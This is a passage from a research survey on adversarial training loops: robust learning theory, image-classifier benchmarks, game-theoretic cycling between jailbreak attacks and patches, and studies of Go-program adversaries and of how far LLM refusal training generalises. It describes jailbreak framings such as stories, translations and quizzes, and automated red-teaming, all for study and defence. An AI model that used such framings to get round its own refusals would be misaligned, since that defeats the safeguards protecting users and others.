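The guarantee doesn't require distance if there are only finitely many candidate models. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, analyse loops that write programs to meet a formal specification. A learner proposes a program, a verifier looks for a counterexample, and the learner proposes another program consistent with all the examples so far. Each counterexample rules out at least the current program, so a loop with finitely many candidates must end, provided that every round gives the learner new information and some candidate is correct. Jha and Seshia note that the loop is not guaranteed to end if there are infinitely many candidates.

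They also show that the number of counterexamples needed is at least the *teaching dimension* of the set of programs, the smallest number of examples with which a helpful teacher could single out any program in the set. A verifier chosen for its ability to find errors won't necessarily pick such informative examples, so the loop may need more.

Neural networks of a given size also form a finite set, because computers store their weights with limited precision. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. A loop that ruled out one setting per round would end eventually, but the number of rounds could be so large that the guarantee has no practical use.

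### Learning from a perfect attacker

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, obtain much smaller limits by counting mistakes. They assume a *perfect attack oracle*, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either returns an allowed alteration of the example that the classifier mislabels or correctly reports that none exists. The defender does not need to know which alterations are allowed.

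Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, goes through the training examples in order. Whenever the oracle finds a successful attack, the algorithm adds it to a list and updates the classifier using the whole list. It stops after one complete pass without a successful attack. For the best possible learner, the number of updates is at most the *Littlestone dimension* of the set of models under consideration. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner when some model in the set would have been right every time.

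For example, suppose each of 1,024 models answers "yes" up to a different cut-off on a line and "no" beyond it. A learner that always predicts with the middle remaining cut-off can discard half of the candidates after each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If the cut-off can be any real number, halving never leaves a single candidate. The Littlestone dimension is then infinite, and an adversary can force mistakes forever, much as in the example with $\theta$.

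The theorem requires a fixed attack set, but the set can have any shape and need not be bounded. It also assumes that some available model makes no errors under attack. If no such model exists, a variant of the method keeps the error to at most twice the best achievable rate, plus a small margin. These guarantees extend to new examples from the same source. With enough training examples, the error under attack on new examples is probably small, though attacks can still succeed on a small share of them.

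For the network with a billion 16-bit weights, halving would allow at most 16 billion mistakes, vastly fewer than ruling out one setting at a time. But the learner would have to take a majority vote among all the settings not yet ruled out, which nobody can compute. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not be easy to implement, and that perfect attack oracles are generally intractable. They also show that the limit on successful attacks applies to imperfect attackers, though the end of the loop then doesn't guarantee that the classifier will resist a different attacker. For ordinary adversarial training, they know of no formal guarantee that a classifier will resist future attacks, even from the attack algorithm used to train it.

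### Image classifiers

Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes come closest to meeting the premises. The limit $\varepsilon$ on those changes makes the set of attacks fixed and bounded. People can still label the altered images, which suggests that a robust classifier is possible in principle, although a given network may be unable to become one.

Even here the counting argument gives no useful limit. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small test images, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. The volume argument also works when distance is measured by the largest pixel change, so if each patch covered half the permitted change, the limit would be $5^{3072}$, or more than $10^{2147}$ rounds for one image. Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that a patch covers a minimum distance or that later training preserves it. And since each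 image has its own attack set, a loop that finished on every training image could still leave new images vulnerable.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. Its main test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8. The leading model's accuracy is 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% under attack, so these small changes make it wrong on about a fifth of the test images. A model from 2019 scores 59.53% on the same test, so the best result has risen by about 14 points since then. The leading entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place.

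The larger photographs of ImageNet are harder to defend. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 62.12% for one large model there, even though the attacker may change each pixel value by only 4. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The same model is right on 78.80% of unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 93.58% for an ordinary reference model. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model reaches 93.68%, compared with 99.44% for the ordinary reference model.

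These scores also depend on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested with projected gradient descent, and stronger attacks have since lowered the scores of models trained this way, usually by a few points. In a demonstration on 50 images, Croce and colleagues found that the 2019 model kept 58% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 52% after two of AutoAttack's four attacks, a difference of three images. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that the leading CIFAR-10 model scored 76.36% under 50 steps of projected gradient descent, 2.65 points above the model's leaderboard score.

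A difference of a few points between attacks can reverse a comparison. MeanSparse modifies a finished model by suppressing small variations in its internal features. Under projected gradient descent, it raised the leading model's robust accuracy from 76.36% to 78.21%. But on the leaderboard, which uses a stronger attack, the modified model scores 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score there. Someone who tested only with projected gradient descent would have counted the change as progress.

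To limit such errors, RobustBench accepts only models that give the same output every time, have usable gradients, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that lack these properties often only mask gradients. RobustBench also invites results from adaptive attacks, because developers could otherwise tune their models to AutoAttack.

These figures do not show the loop ending, because attackers still succeed on many images after years of work on a problem with a precise goal, an automatic judge and full access to the model. The kind of attack that the defenders trained against accounts for most of the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy, and stronger attacks account for only a small part.

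Success within the attack set also may not carry over to changes outside it. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three models trained to resist small changes scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But fog is an extreme case, and adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage.

### Language models have no comparable attack set

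The premises are much harder even to state for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers nearly always let the attacker use any input, since any input might produce a harmful answer. Some threat models also let the attacker fine-tune the model or remove parts of it. This would be pointless to study in an image classifier, because the attacker could trivially make it inaccurate, but someone seeking harmful information from a language model may not care if the model gets worse at everything else.

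It can also be unclear what belongs in the set. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text but, as Rando and colleagues note, does not reveal a meaningful weakness. Developers who leave out such prompts need a rule for doing so, and no such rule is generally accepted.

A limit on prompt length would make the set finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The counting argument also needs a measure of distance that predicts what a patch will stop. Two prompts that differ by one word can have very different effects, while a story and a translation request with hardly a word in common may exploit the same gap in refusal training. Nobody has a measure of distance between prompts that would let a developer guarantee that each patch stops everything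 within $r$.

Searching for attacks is also harder with text than with images. Gradients can guide an attack on an image because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but text can only change by whole tokens. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst prompts. Harm is also difficult to express as a precise loss function, so even a very strong search would need a reliable judge to identify harmful outputs.

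Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that jailbreaks might be simpler than attacks on image classifiers in one respect. A classifier has to label every altered image correctly, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour, whatever the context. Since a chatbot can always refuse a harmful request, it is easier to believe that an acceptable model exists. But the option to refuse doesn't limit the set of possible attacks or make the search for them complete. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding work on smaller, formally defined problems, where they can at least measure progress.

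### What the end of a loop would establish

Suppose all five premises held for the lock-picking chatbot, and the attack set was every prompt up to a certain length. The loop would end, and no prompt in that set could get the chatbot to explain how to open someone else's lock. But the capability might not be removed, because fine-tuning might still restore it. To establish removal, the set would also have to include relearning attacks, judged against a never-trained baseline.

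## Why the two sides can cycle instead of settling

The guarantee that a loop ends assumes that no patch undoes an earlier one. Without that assumption, a loop can run forever even if only three attacks exist. The attacker can succeed in every round even if each patch works perfectly against the attack that prompted it.

### A loop with three attacks

Suppose an attacker can get the lock-picking question past the chatbot only by framing it as a story, a translation exercise or a quiz. The company can fine-tune the model against any one of these, but this weakens its refusals of the other two. The invented numbers below are attack success rates, in percent, for each pairing of attack and patch.

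| | Story | Translation | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story patch | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Translation patch | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Quiz patch | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The company starts with the story patch, and the attacker finds that translation always works. The company trains against translation, which stops that attack but leaves the model vulnerable to the quiz. The attacker switches to the quiz, the company patches it, and now the story works every time. When the company patches the story, it is back where it started after three rounds. At every step, each side makes the best possible reply to the other's latest move. The company's records would show three consecutive patches, each cutting the success rate of the current attack from 100% to 0%.

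This game has the structure of rock-paper-scissors. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. No pairing of one patch with one attack qualifies here, because one side always gains by switching. An equilibrium does exist if both sides can choose at random. Let $q_S$, $q_T$ and $q_Q$ be the probabilities that the story-patched, translation-patched and quiz-patched model answers a request. The success rates of the three attacks are then

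$$\begin{aligned}\text{Story: } & 50q_T+100q_Q\\ \text{Translation: } & 100q_S+50q_Q\\ \text{Quiz: } & 50q_S+100q_T\end{aligned}$$

If the attacker has nothing to gain by switching, all three rates equal the same number $v$. Adding them up gives $150(q_S+q_T+q_Q)=3v$, and since the probabilities sum to 1, $v=50$. Substituting $v=50$ gives a probability of one third for each model. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses each attack a third of the time. No attack succeeds more than half the time against this mixture, but each model on its own has an attack that always beats it.

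The 50% applies to a single attempt, so if the company picks a new model at random for each request, an attacker can keep trying. Random choice therefore protects the chatbot much better when a failed attempt is penalized, for example with an account ban.

### Average play and latest play

In 1951 George Brown proposed *fictitious play*, in which each side responds to all of the other's past moves instead of only the last one. Julia Robinson proved the same year that if the game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss) and each side has finitely many strategies, the shares of time the two sides give to their strategies approach an equilibrium. In the chatbot example, the shares approach one third each, though the latest moves may keep cycling.

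Learning gradually does not stop the cycling. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied players who shift their probabilities smoothly towards whatever would have done well so far, with a penalty that discourages them from staking everything on one strategy. This family of methods includes versions of gradient descent. The gap between the players' average results and those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the time played. But if the equilibrium uses every strategy with some probability, play does not converge to it. From almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely many times.

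The proof combines two facts. First, if we plot a cloud of starting points by how far ahead each strategy's accumulated score is, the cloud may change shape during play but its volume stays the same, so it can't shrink onto the equilibrium. Second, a particular measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, so play can't drift away. By a theorem Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, play must then keep returning close to where it started. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) identifies this distance with the energy of a mechanical system. Because that energy is constant, the players never settle, just as a pendulum without friction never comes to rest.

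Mertikopoulos and colleagues also found that play settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and each side plays one fixed strategy in it. In a patching loop, the defender's fixed strategy would be one model that is the best choice against the attacker's best attack. If every patch weakens the model somewhere else, such a model may not exist. These theorems cover finite games in continuous time, so they can't be used to predict what a particular neural network will do. But they show that two sides that keep learning from each other need not eventually settle down.

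### Deploying only the latest model

Robinson's guarantee is about the average of the models the loop produced, so a developer who wants to rely on it has to keep every one of them and choose one at random for each request. But developers usually release only the latest model. In the chatbot example, some attack always works on the latest model, however many rounds the company has run.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when both the classifier and the attacker can randomise, there are strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, and suggests that randomised classifiers could therefore be substantially more robust. The guarantee applies to choosing between models at random, so it does not cover averaging the weights of recent models, a common way to steady training. A network with averaged weights may behave quite differently from a random mixture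 of those models.

### Adversarial training that never converges

Cycling also occurs outside artificial payoff tables. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it in a linear classifier, which labels each input $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of a weighted sum of its features. In the paper's synthetic data, one robust feature matches the label 70% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. About 2,000 other features are each only weakly predictive, with an average value of 0.01 times the label. Together, these weak features predict the label almost perfectly, but the attacker can shift each of them by 0.02, twice the size of that average.

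For example, a faint feature might start with a positive weight and an average of 0.01 times the label. The attacker shifts it by 0.02 against the label, which changes the average to $-0.01$ times the label. The defender trains on the shifted data and gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shift, the average becomes 0.03 times the label, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on such a feature can never stay positive or stay negative from one round to the next. They also prove that training never converges if there are enough faint features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, because the classifier keeps relying on those features.

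The game still has an equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores the faint features. At this equilibrium, the attacker shifts each faint feature by 0.01, which is less than the largest possible shift but just enough to bring the feature's average to zero. The defender therefore gains nothing by giving the feature a positive or negative weight.

The procedure that Balcan and colleagues propose, *Optimal Adversarial Training*, doesn't train against an attack made for the previous weights. It writes the attack as a function of the weights that are being trained. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst shift is known exactly: the attacker moves every feature by the maximum $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts most. Substituting this into the training objective gives

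$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;1-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part is the loss, which is zero when the classifier is right by a large enough margin, and the last part is the penalty on large weights. A unit of weight on a faint feature adds 0.01 to the margin on average, but the term with $\varepsilon$ subtracts 0.02, so the best weight for that feature is zero.

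In the experiment, alternating training produced a classifier that labeled all the unaltered data correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero. Optimal Adversarial Training scored 70% on both measures, which is what the robust feature alone allows. Balcan and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with their procedure and 20% with alternating training.

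The amount of training the defender does in each round strongly affects robustness. With one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust on the digits. A second step lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by about 10 points, and a third brought the drop to almost 20. Danskin's theorem supports only a single step against a fresh attack, and further steps fit the model to shifts that the attacker will soon reverse. Mądry and colleagues refresh the attack before every training step, which should reduce this problem. A company that fully fine-tunes its chatbot on each batch of jailbreaks is closer to the multi-step case, where training cycles.

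Optimal Adversarial Training depends on a formula for the worst attack, and no such formula exists for neural networks. Balcan and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that existing analyses of equilibria in adversarial training cover only toy models.

### Remembering old opponents

The simplest remedy is replay, which means keeping the attacks from earlier rounds in the training data, as Dinan and colleagues did with offensive messages. In the chatbot example, the company would train its third model on stories, translations and quizzes together. If one model can refuse all three, the loop ends. If training a model to refuse one kind of request always makes it worse at refusing another, replay can only produce a compromise.

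A more elaborate remedy is to train against a population of past opponents. The *double oracle* method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, works as follows:

1. Each side keeps a list of the strategies it has found so far.
2. The method computes the mixed equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists.
3. Each side looks for the best reply to the other's mixture, including replies that are not on its list.
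4. Any better reply joins the list, and the method repeats. It stops when neither side can improve.

Suppose the chatbot company has the story and translation patches, and the attacker knows only the story and translation attacks. In the restricted equilibrium, the company uses the translation patch two thirds of the time, and 33% of attacks succeed. The attacker then discovers the quiz attack, which succeeds 83% of the time against that mixture. Once the quiz attack and the quiz patch are added, the method gives each side's three options equal shares, and 50% of attacks succeed.

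In a finite game this must end at an equilibrium, because every round before the last adds a strategy. But it needs an attacker that can find the best reply, and the example shows how misleading the restricted result is before the equilibrium is reached. It can also require the defender to deploy several models. For language models, researchers can use a population of opponents without doing the exact calculation. OpenAI trains its automated attacker GPT-Red against a population of defenders. Remembering old attacks does not prevent new ones. In an experiment with Go programs, the attackers kept finding ways to win even though neither side forgot.

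### Hardening a malware detector

A network security experiment shows how much difference replay can make. Novo and Morla (2020), in *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, trained a neural network to recognise malware communicating with the server that controls it. The traffic is encrypted, so the detector relies on 86 measurements, such as how long a connection lasts and how many packets it contains. In each of five rounds, the attacker used the detector's gradient to alter these measurements in a single step, and the defender trained a new detector.

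Novo and Morla compared three sets of training data, all of which included harmless traffic. One added only the latest attacks, another the latest attacks and the original malware, and the third the original malware and the attacks from every round so far. The table shows the percentage of each round's new attacks that got past the detector they were made for. The last column shows the miss rate of the detector trained after round 5 on the round of attacks it handled worst.

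| Malware in the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final detector, worst round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest attacks only | 95.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Original and latest attacks | 95.0 | 90.2 | 59.7 | 8.9 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| Original and all attacks | 95.0 | 99.5 | 14.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

When training used the original malware and only the latest attacks, no detector resisted the attacks from all five rounds. The detectors from the first two rounds of training missed 0.1% of the first round's attacks, but the detector from the third missed 85.4% of them. The detector trained only on the latest attacks no longer detected any of the original malware. With full replay, the final detector missed at most 0.1% of the attacks from any round.

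That last figure mostly shows that the detector fit its training data, which included attacks from every round. The new attacks are a better test, and their success rate also fell with full replay, from 95.0% to 3.0%. But Novo and Morla report no new attack on the final detector. They also used the same single-step attack throughout, so gradient masking could explain some of the improvement. Full replay also has a practical drawback, because the training set grows in every round.

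### Equilibrium claims for language models

Some recent work on language models presents the loop as a game and proves that its equilibrium is safe. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train two separate language models, an attacker and a defender, switching between them every 15 steps. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests, the defender answers them, and a judge model scores the answers.

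Wen and colleagues' theorem is about a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends, and the attacker does as well as it can against that defender. They call a reply safe if its reward is zero or more, and assume that every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal. They prove that at this equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe reply to any prompt.

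In the proof, the defender's best reply must earn at least as much reward as the fallback, so its reward can't be negative. If the defender chooses at random among several replies, each must earn the maximum, because any worse reply would lower the average. Wen and colleagues contrast this with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method whose theorem guarantees safety only on average and so allows occasional unsafe replies.

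The assumption about a fallback is reasonable. Under the training rewards, a reply that the judge labels safe earns at least 0.5, even if it refuses a harmless request, while a reply labeled unsafe earns at most $-0.5$. The theorem also assumes that a best reply exists and, for simplicity, that the equilibrium is unique. But the guarantee relies on the judge's labels, so a reply it counts as safe may still be harmful if the judge is wrong.

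A larger problem is that the definition of the equilibrium already contains most of the conclusion. A defender that gives the best possible reply to every prompt will never do worse than refuse. The theorem doesn't provide a way to train such a defender. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable, and they approximate it with alternating training. That training rewards good replies only to prompts the attacker produces, and alternating best replies led to cycling in both the chatbot example and Balcan and colleagues' classifier.

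Wen and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at different stages of training and tested them against one another on 320 harmful requests. This is a good way to look for cycling, because an early attacker would beat a late defender that had forgotten how to resist early attacks. They report that the attacker improved at first, the defender adapted quickly, and the attacker then had increasing difficulty finding better attacks. They conclude that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. But the results would look much the same if this particular attacker had failed to find attacks that would still work.

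Other tests show that the defender had not reached the equilibrium in the theorem, where no attack would work. The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of a set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, down from 70.1% before training, as scored by the judge used in training. With GPT-4o as the judge, five automated attack methods succeeded between 11% and 55% of the time against the trained model. In conversations of several turns, at least one of ten strategies worked for 85.4% of harmful goals, compared with 94.9% before training.

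It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from letting the attacker learn. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker and trained only the defender, the success rate on the same 2,000 prompts was 12.7%, lower than with the full method. But the full method did better on harmless requests, answering 94.5% of one test set, compared with 81.2% with the frozen attacker.

The trained attacker was much stronger than an untrained one against most models. On 600 harmful requests, training raised the attacker's success rate against the original Qwen model from 37.3% to 58.0%. Against the defender it had trained with, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the untrained one. That difference is only nine requests and could be chance, but training gave the attacker no advantage against this defender. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the defender having adapted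 to the way this attacker rewrites requests.

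## Patches that stop only nearby attacks

The limit on the number of rounds depends on every patch stopping all attacks within some minimum distance of the one that prompted it. If that distance is small, a loop can preserve every earlier patch and still leave most attacks to be stopped. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the board game Go, where a program can be far stronger than any human and still lose to an opponent that amateurs beat.

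### The cyclic attack in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead from those suggestions. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. A KataGo network from December 2023 needed only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

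*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) described an adversary program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until the adversary has surrounded and captured it. The attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. A person can easily defend by capturing the small group first. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs defeat it.

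Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether patching could remove this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Go looks like a favourable case because an attacker can only make legal moves, the winner is clear, and playing robustly doesn't conflict with playing well. Their attackers could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

### Training on hand-made positions

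KataGo's developer, David Wu, made the first patch. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other ring positions. The patched networks defended well against the original adversary, but further training made the adversary effective again. One retrained version won 47% of games against the May 2023 network, and a later one won 65% against the December 2023 network, both at 4,096 visits.

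Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned to use rings. This adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, more oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training this adversary from an existing one took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor),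 compared with about 41,500 for the network.

The larger-ring attack also worked on the older network. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of games against the December 2023 version, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained for that version. So the weakness predated the February patch, which did not remove it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's patches relied on people to spot and write down the positions. Tseng and colleagues also automated the loop, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze the defender and trained the adversary to beat it. They ran nine rounds, and no defender trained against the ninth adversary.

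The defender's training data was large enough to include games from every earlier round. This full replay, which had worked well for the malware detector, wasn't a deliberate choice. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on.

Tseng and colleagues played the adversaries from all rounds against the defenders from all rounds to see how the two sides had changed. A defender with at least 16 visits usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. The adversaries also did well against earlier defenders, including those they had not recently played. They usually beat the defender from their own round when it had few visits, and some still won when it had many.

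The final defender had learned to handle the first eight adversaries, but the ninth beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two validation adversaries that never had access to the intermediate defenders. One started from the early checkpoint without the ring attack and found its own version of the attack, winning 81% of games at 512 visits. The other started from the original ring adversary and won 91%.

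The table shows adversary win rates in percent at three levels of search. A dash means the study's main results don't include a figure. The last column shows the adversary's total training compute as a percentage of the defender's, and both totals include the earlier versions each was built from.

| Defender | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
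| KataGo 2022, unpatched | Original ring | – | 97 | – | 10 |
| KataGo December 2023 | Gift | 91 | – | – | 6 |
| KataGo December 2023 | Retrained ring | – | 65 | 27 | 13 |
| KataGo May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75 | 56 | 9 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59 | 42 | 26 |
| After nine rounds | Validation, early start | 81 | 4 | – | 5 |
| After nine rounds | Validation, ring start | 91 | 5 | – | 9 |

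Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used for the nine patches. The final defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days overstates the compute used for patching, because most of it went into KataGo's original training. Patching a known attack therefore took much less compute than finding the next one, and a defender has to do both if it wants to patch a weakness before an outsider finds it.

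### Neither cycling nor convergence

Each patch stopped the variants it was trained on, but further training produced others that worked. The loop had not converged on a robust player, because the ninth adversary and the validation adversaries still succeeded. It was not cycling either, because the defender kept what it had learned and early adversaries did not start to beat late defenders again.

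All nine adversaries in the loop used a ring. They differed in the ring's position and size, and especially in the shape of the small group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. In terms of the counting argument, a human player's patch covers the whole family of ring attacks, while the network's patch covers a small part of it. The limit on rounds depends on how far apart two attacks are for the network, and they can be far apart even when they look nearly identical to a person.

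Nine rounds can't show whether the network's patches have some minimum reach. If they do, the loop could still end after many more rounds. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might be enough, and suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate them.

The loop did make attacks harder. Neither validation adversary won more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits, and both had stopped improving. But the ninth adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits, so some attacks still worked against heavy search. The patches also weakened the program at ordinary Go. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the unpatched 2022 version beat the final defender in 66% of games.

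A pause in the attacker's progress could also be misleading. The ninth adversary beat even the defenders from rounds five, six and eight, whose own adversaries had done poorly against them. Someone who had stopped at one of those rounds might have wrongly thought the loop was nearly finished. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

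Wu had suggested that the ring weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may evaluate large rings badly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against such a network, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536. Convolution is therefore an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues instead suspect training by self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely reach positions that expose the error.

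The *ResTNet* project (2024) combined the two kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid resisted a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable. These experiments cover KataGo's networks only up to May 2024. Wu began releasing larger networks that month, but the study did not attack them, so its results do not establish whether later versions have the same weakness.

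### The Evaluation Game

*The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) models limited patch coverage mathematically. An evaluator looks for prompts that get past a language model's safeguards, and a trainer fine-tunes the model on whatever the evaluator sends. Both create new prompts by transforming old ones. Fine-tuning on a prompt also covers every other prompt within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it, the trainer's generalisation range.

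The simplest version uses a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator has $p$ prompts evenly spaced around the circle and sends them in order, one per round. The trainer stores each prompt it receives and can also train on copies of stored prompts, shifted around the circle by multiples of $1/q$. The outcome depends on whether those copies land close enough to prompts the evaluator has not yet sent.

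The distance between a moved copy and one of the evaluator's prompts is always a multiple of

$$\varepsilon^{\star}=\frac{\gcd(p,q)}{pq}$$

where $\gcd$ is the greatest common divisor. If $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $\varepsilon^{\star}$, a copy covers one of the evaluator's prompts only by landing exactly on it. When $p$ and $q$ have no common factor, a copy never lands on a new prompt, so the trainer has to wait for every prompt to arrive. The evaluator then succeeds in all of the first $p$ rounds.

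Take $p=5$ and $q=3$, which makes the threshold $1/15$, or about 0.067. The evaluator's prompts are at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a range of 0.05, all five get past the trainer. With a range of 0.08, the trainer can finish after three:

1. The evaluator sends 0, and the trainer stores it.
2. The evaluator sends 0.2. The trainer stores it and moves copies of both prompts by two thirds, to about 0.667 and 0.867, which cover 0.6 and 0.8.
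3. The evaluator sends 0.4, the last uncovered prompt, and the trainer stores it.

A slightly larger range thus reduces the number of successful attacks from five to three. Once the range exceeds roughly $1/(2q)$, copies of a single prompt can cover all the others.

The trainer's choice of transformations can matter more than its range. Suppose the evaluator has 100 prompts, the range is extremely small, and the trainer may apply every move to every stored prompt. If the trainer moves copies by hundredths, they land on the evaluator's other prompts, and one round is enough. If it moves them by ninety-ninths, none land on a new prompt, and the loop takes 100 rounds. Similarly, if the chatbot company expands its training data by translating known jailbreaks into other languages, it may preempt an attacker who also translates, but that would do little against one who writes stories.

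The model leaves out several of the harder parts of the problem. The evaluator sends a finite set of prompts in a predictable order, and coverage never shrinks, so the loop always ends and only its length can vary. Real attackers can invent transformations that the trainer has not thought of.

### Refusal and distance

Wang and colleagues also tested whether refusal training works better on prompts similar to the training prompts. They fine-tuned small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 47 jailbreak prompts, repeated until each model had seen 1,600 examples. They then gave the models 2,999 other jailbreak prompts, sampled ten replies to each, and had another language model judge whether each reply was a refusal. They measured each test prompt's distance from the nearest training prompt by comparing the two prompts' internal representations in the original model.

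In all three families, refusal after fine-tuning depended on a prompt's distance from the training set, and was generally lower for more distant prompts. On the measure with the strongest effect, the best-fitting curve was flat near the training prompts, changed over a middle range, and was flat again further away. This resembles the model's covered and uncovered regions, except that the boundary is gradual. The models' scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than two percentage points, and they refused at most one in 30 harmless requests, so they had not simply become worse or started refusing everything.

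Wang and colleagues describe this as "only local generalization", but fine-tuning on 47 prompts had a large effect. The average refusal rate on the test prompts rose from 29.9% to 80.8% for Llama, from 12.1% to 85.6% for Mistral, and from 28.5% to 73.6% for Qwen. These averages overstate how far the effect spread, because the researchers chose 2,615 of the test prompts for being close to the training prompts or to similar ones, and only 384 at random. On the other hand, they analysed the refusal rate after fine-tuning, not how much it changed, so the original models may already have shown part of the pattern.

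The result also depends on how the researchers measured distance. For Mistral, the link was very strong when they represented each prompt by the main direction of its internal activations, but much weaker when they averaged the final layer's activations over the prompt.

### Other kinds of image change

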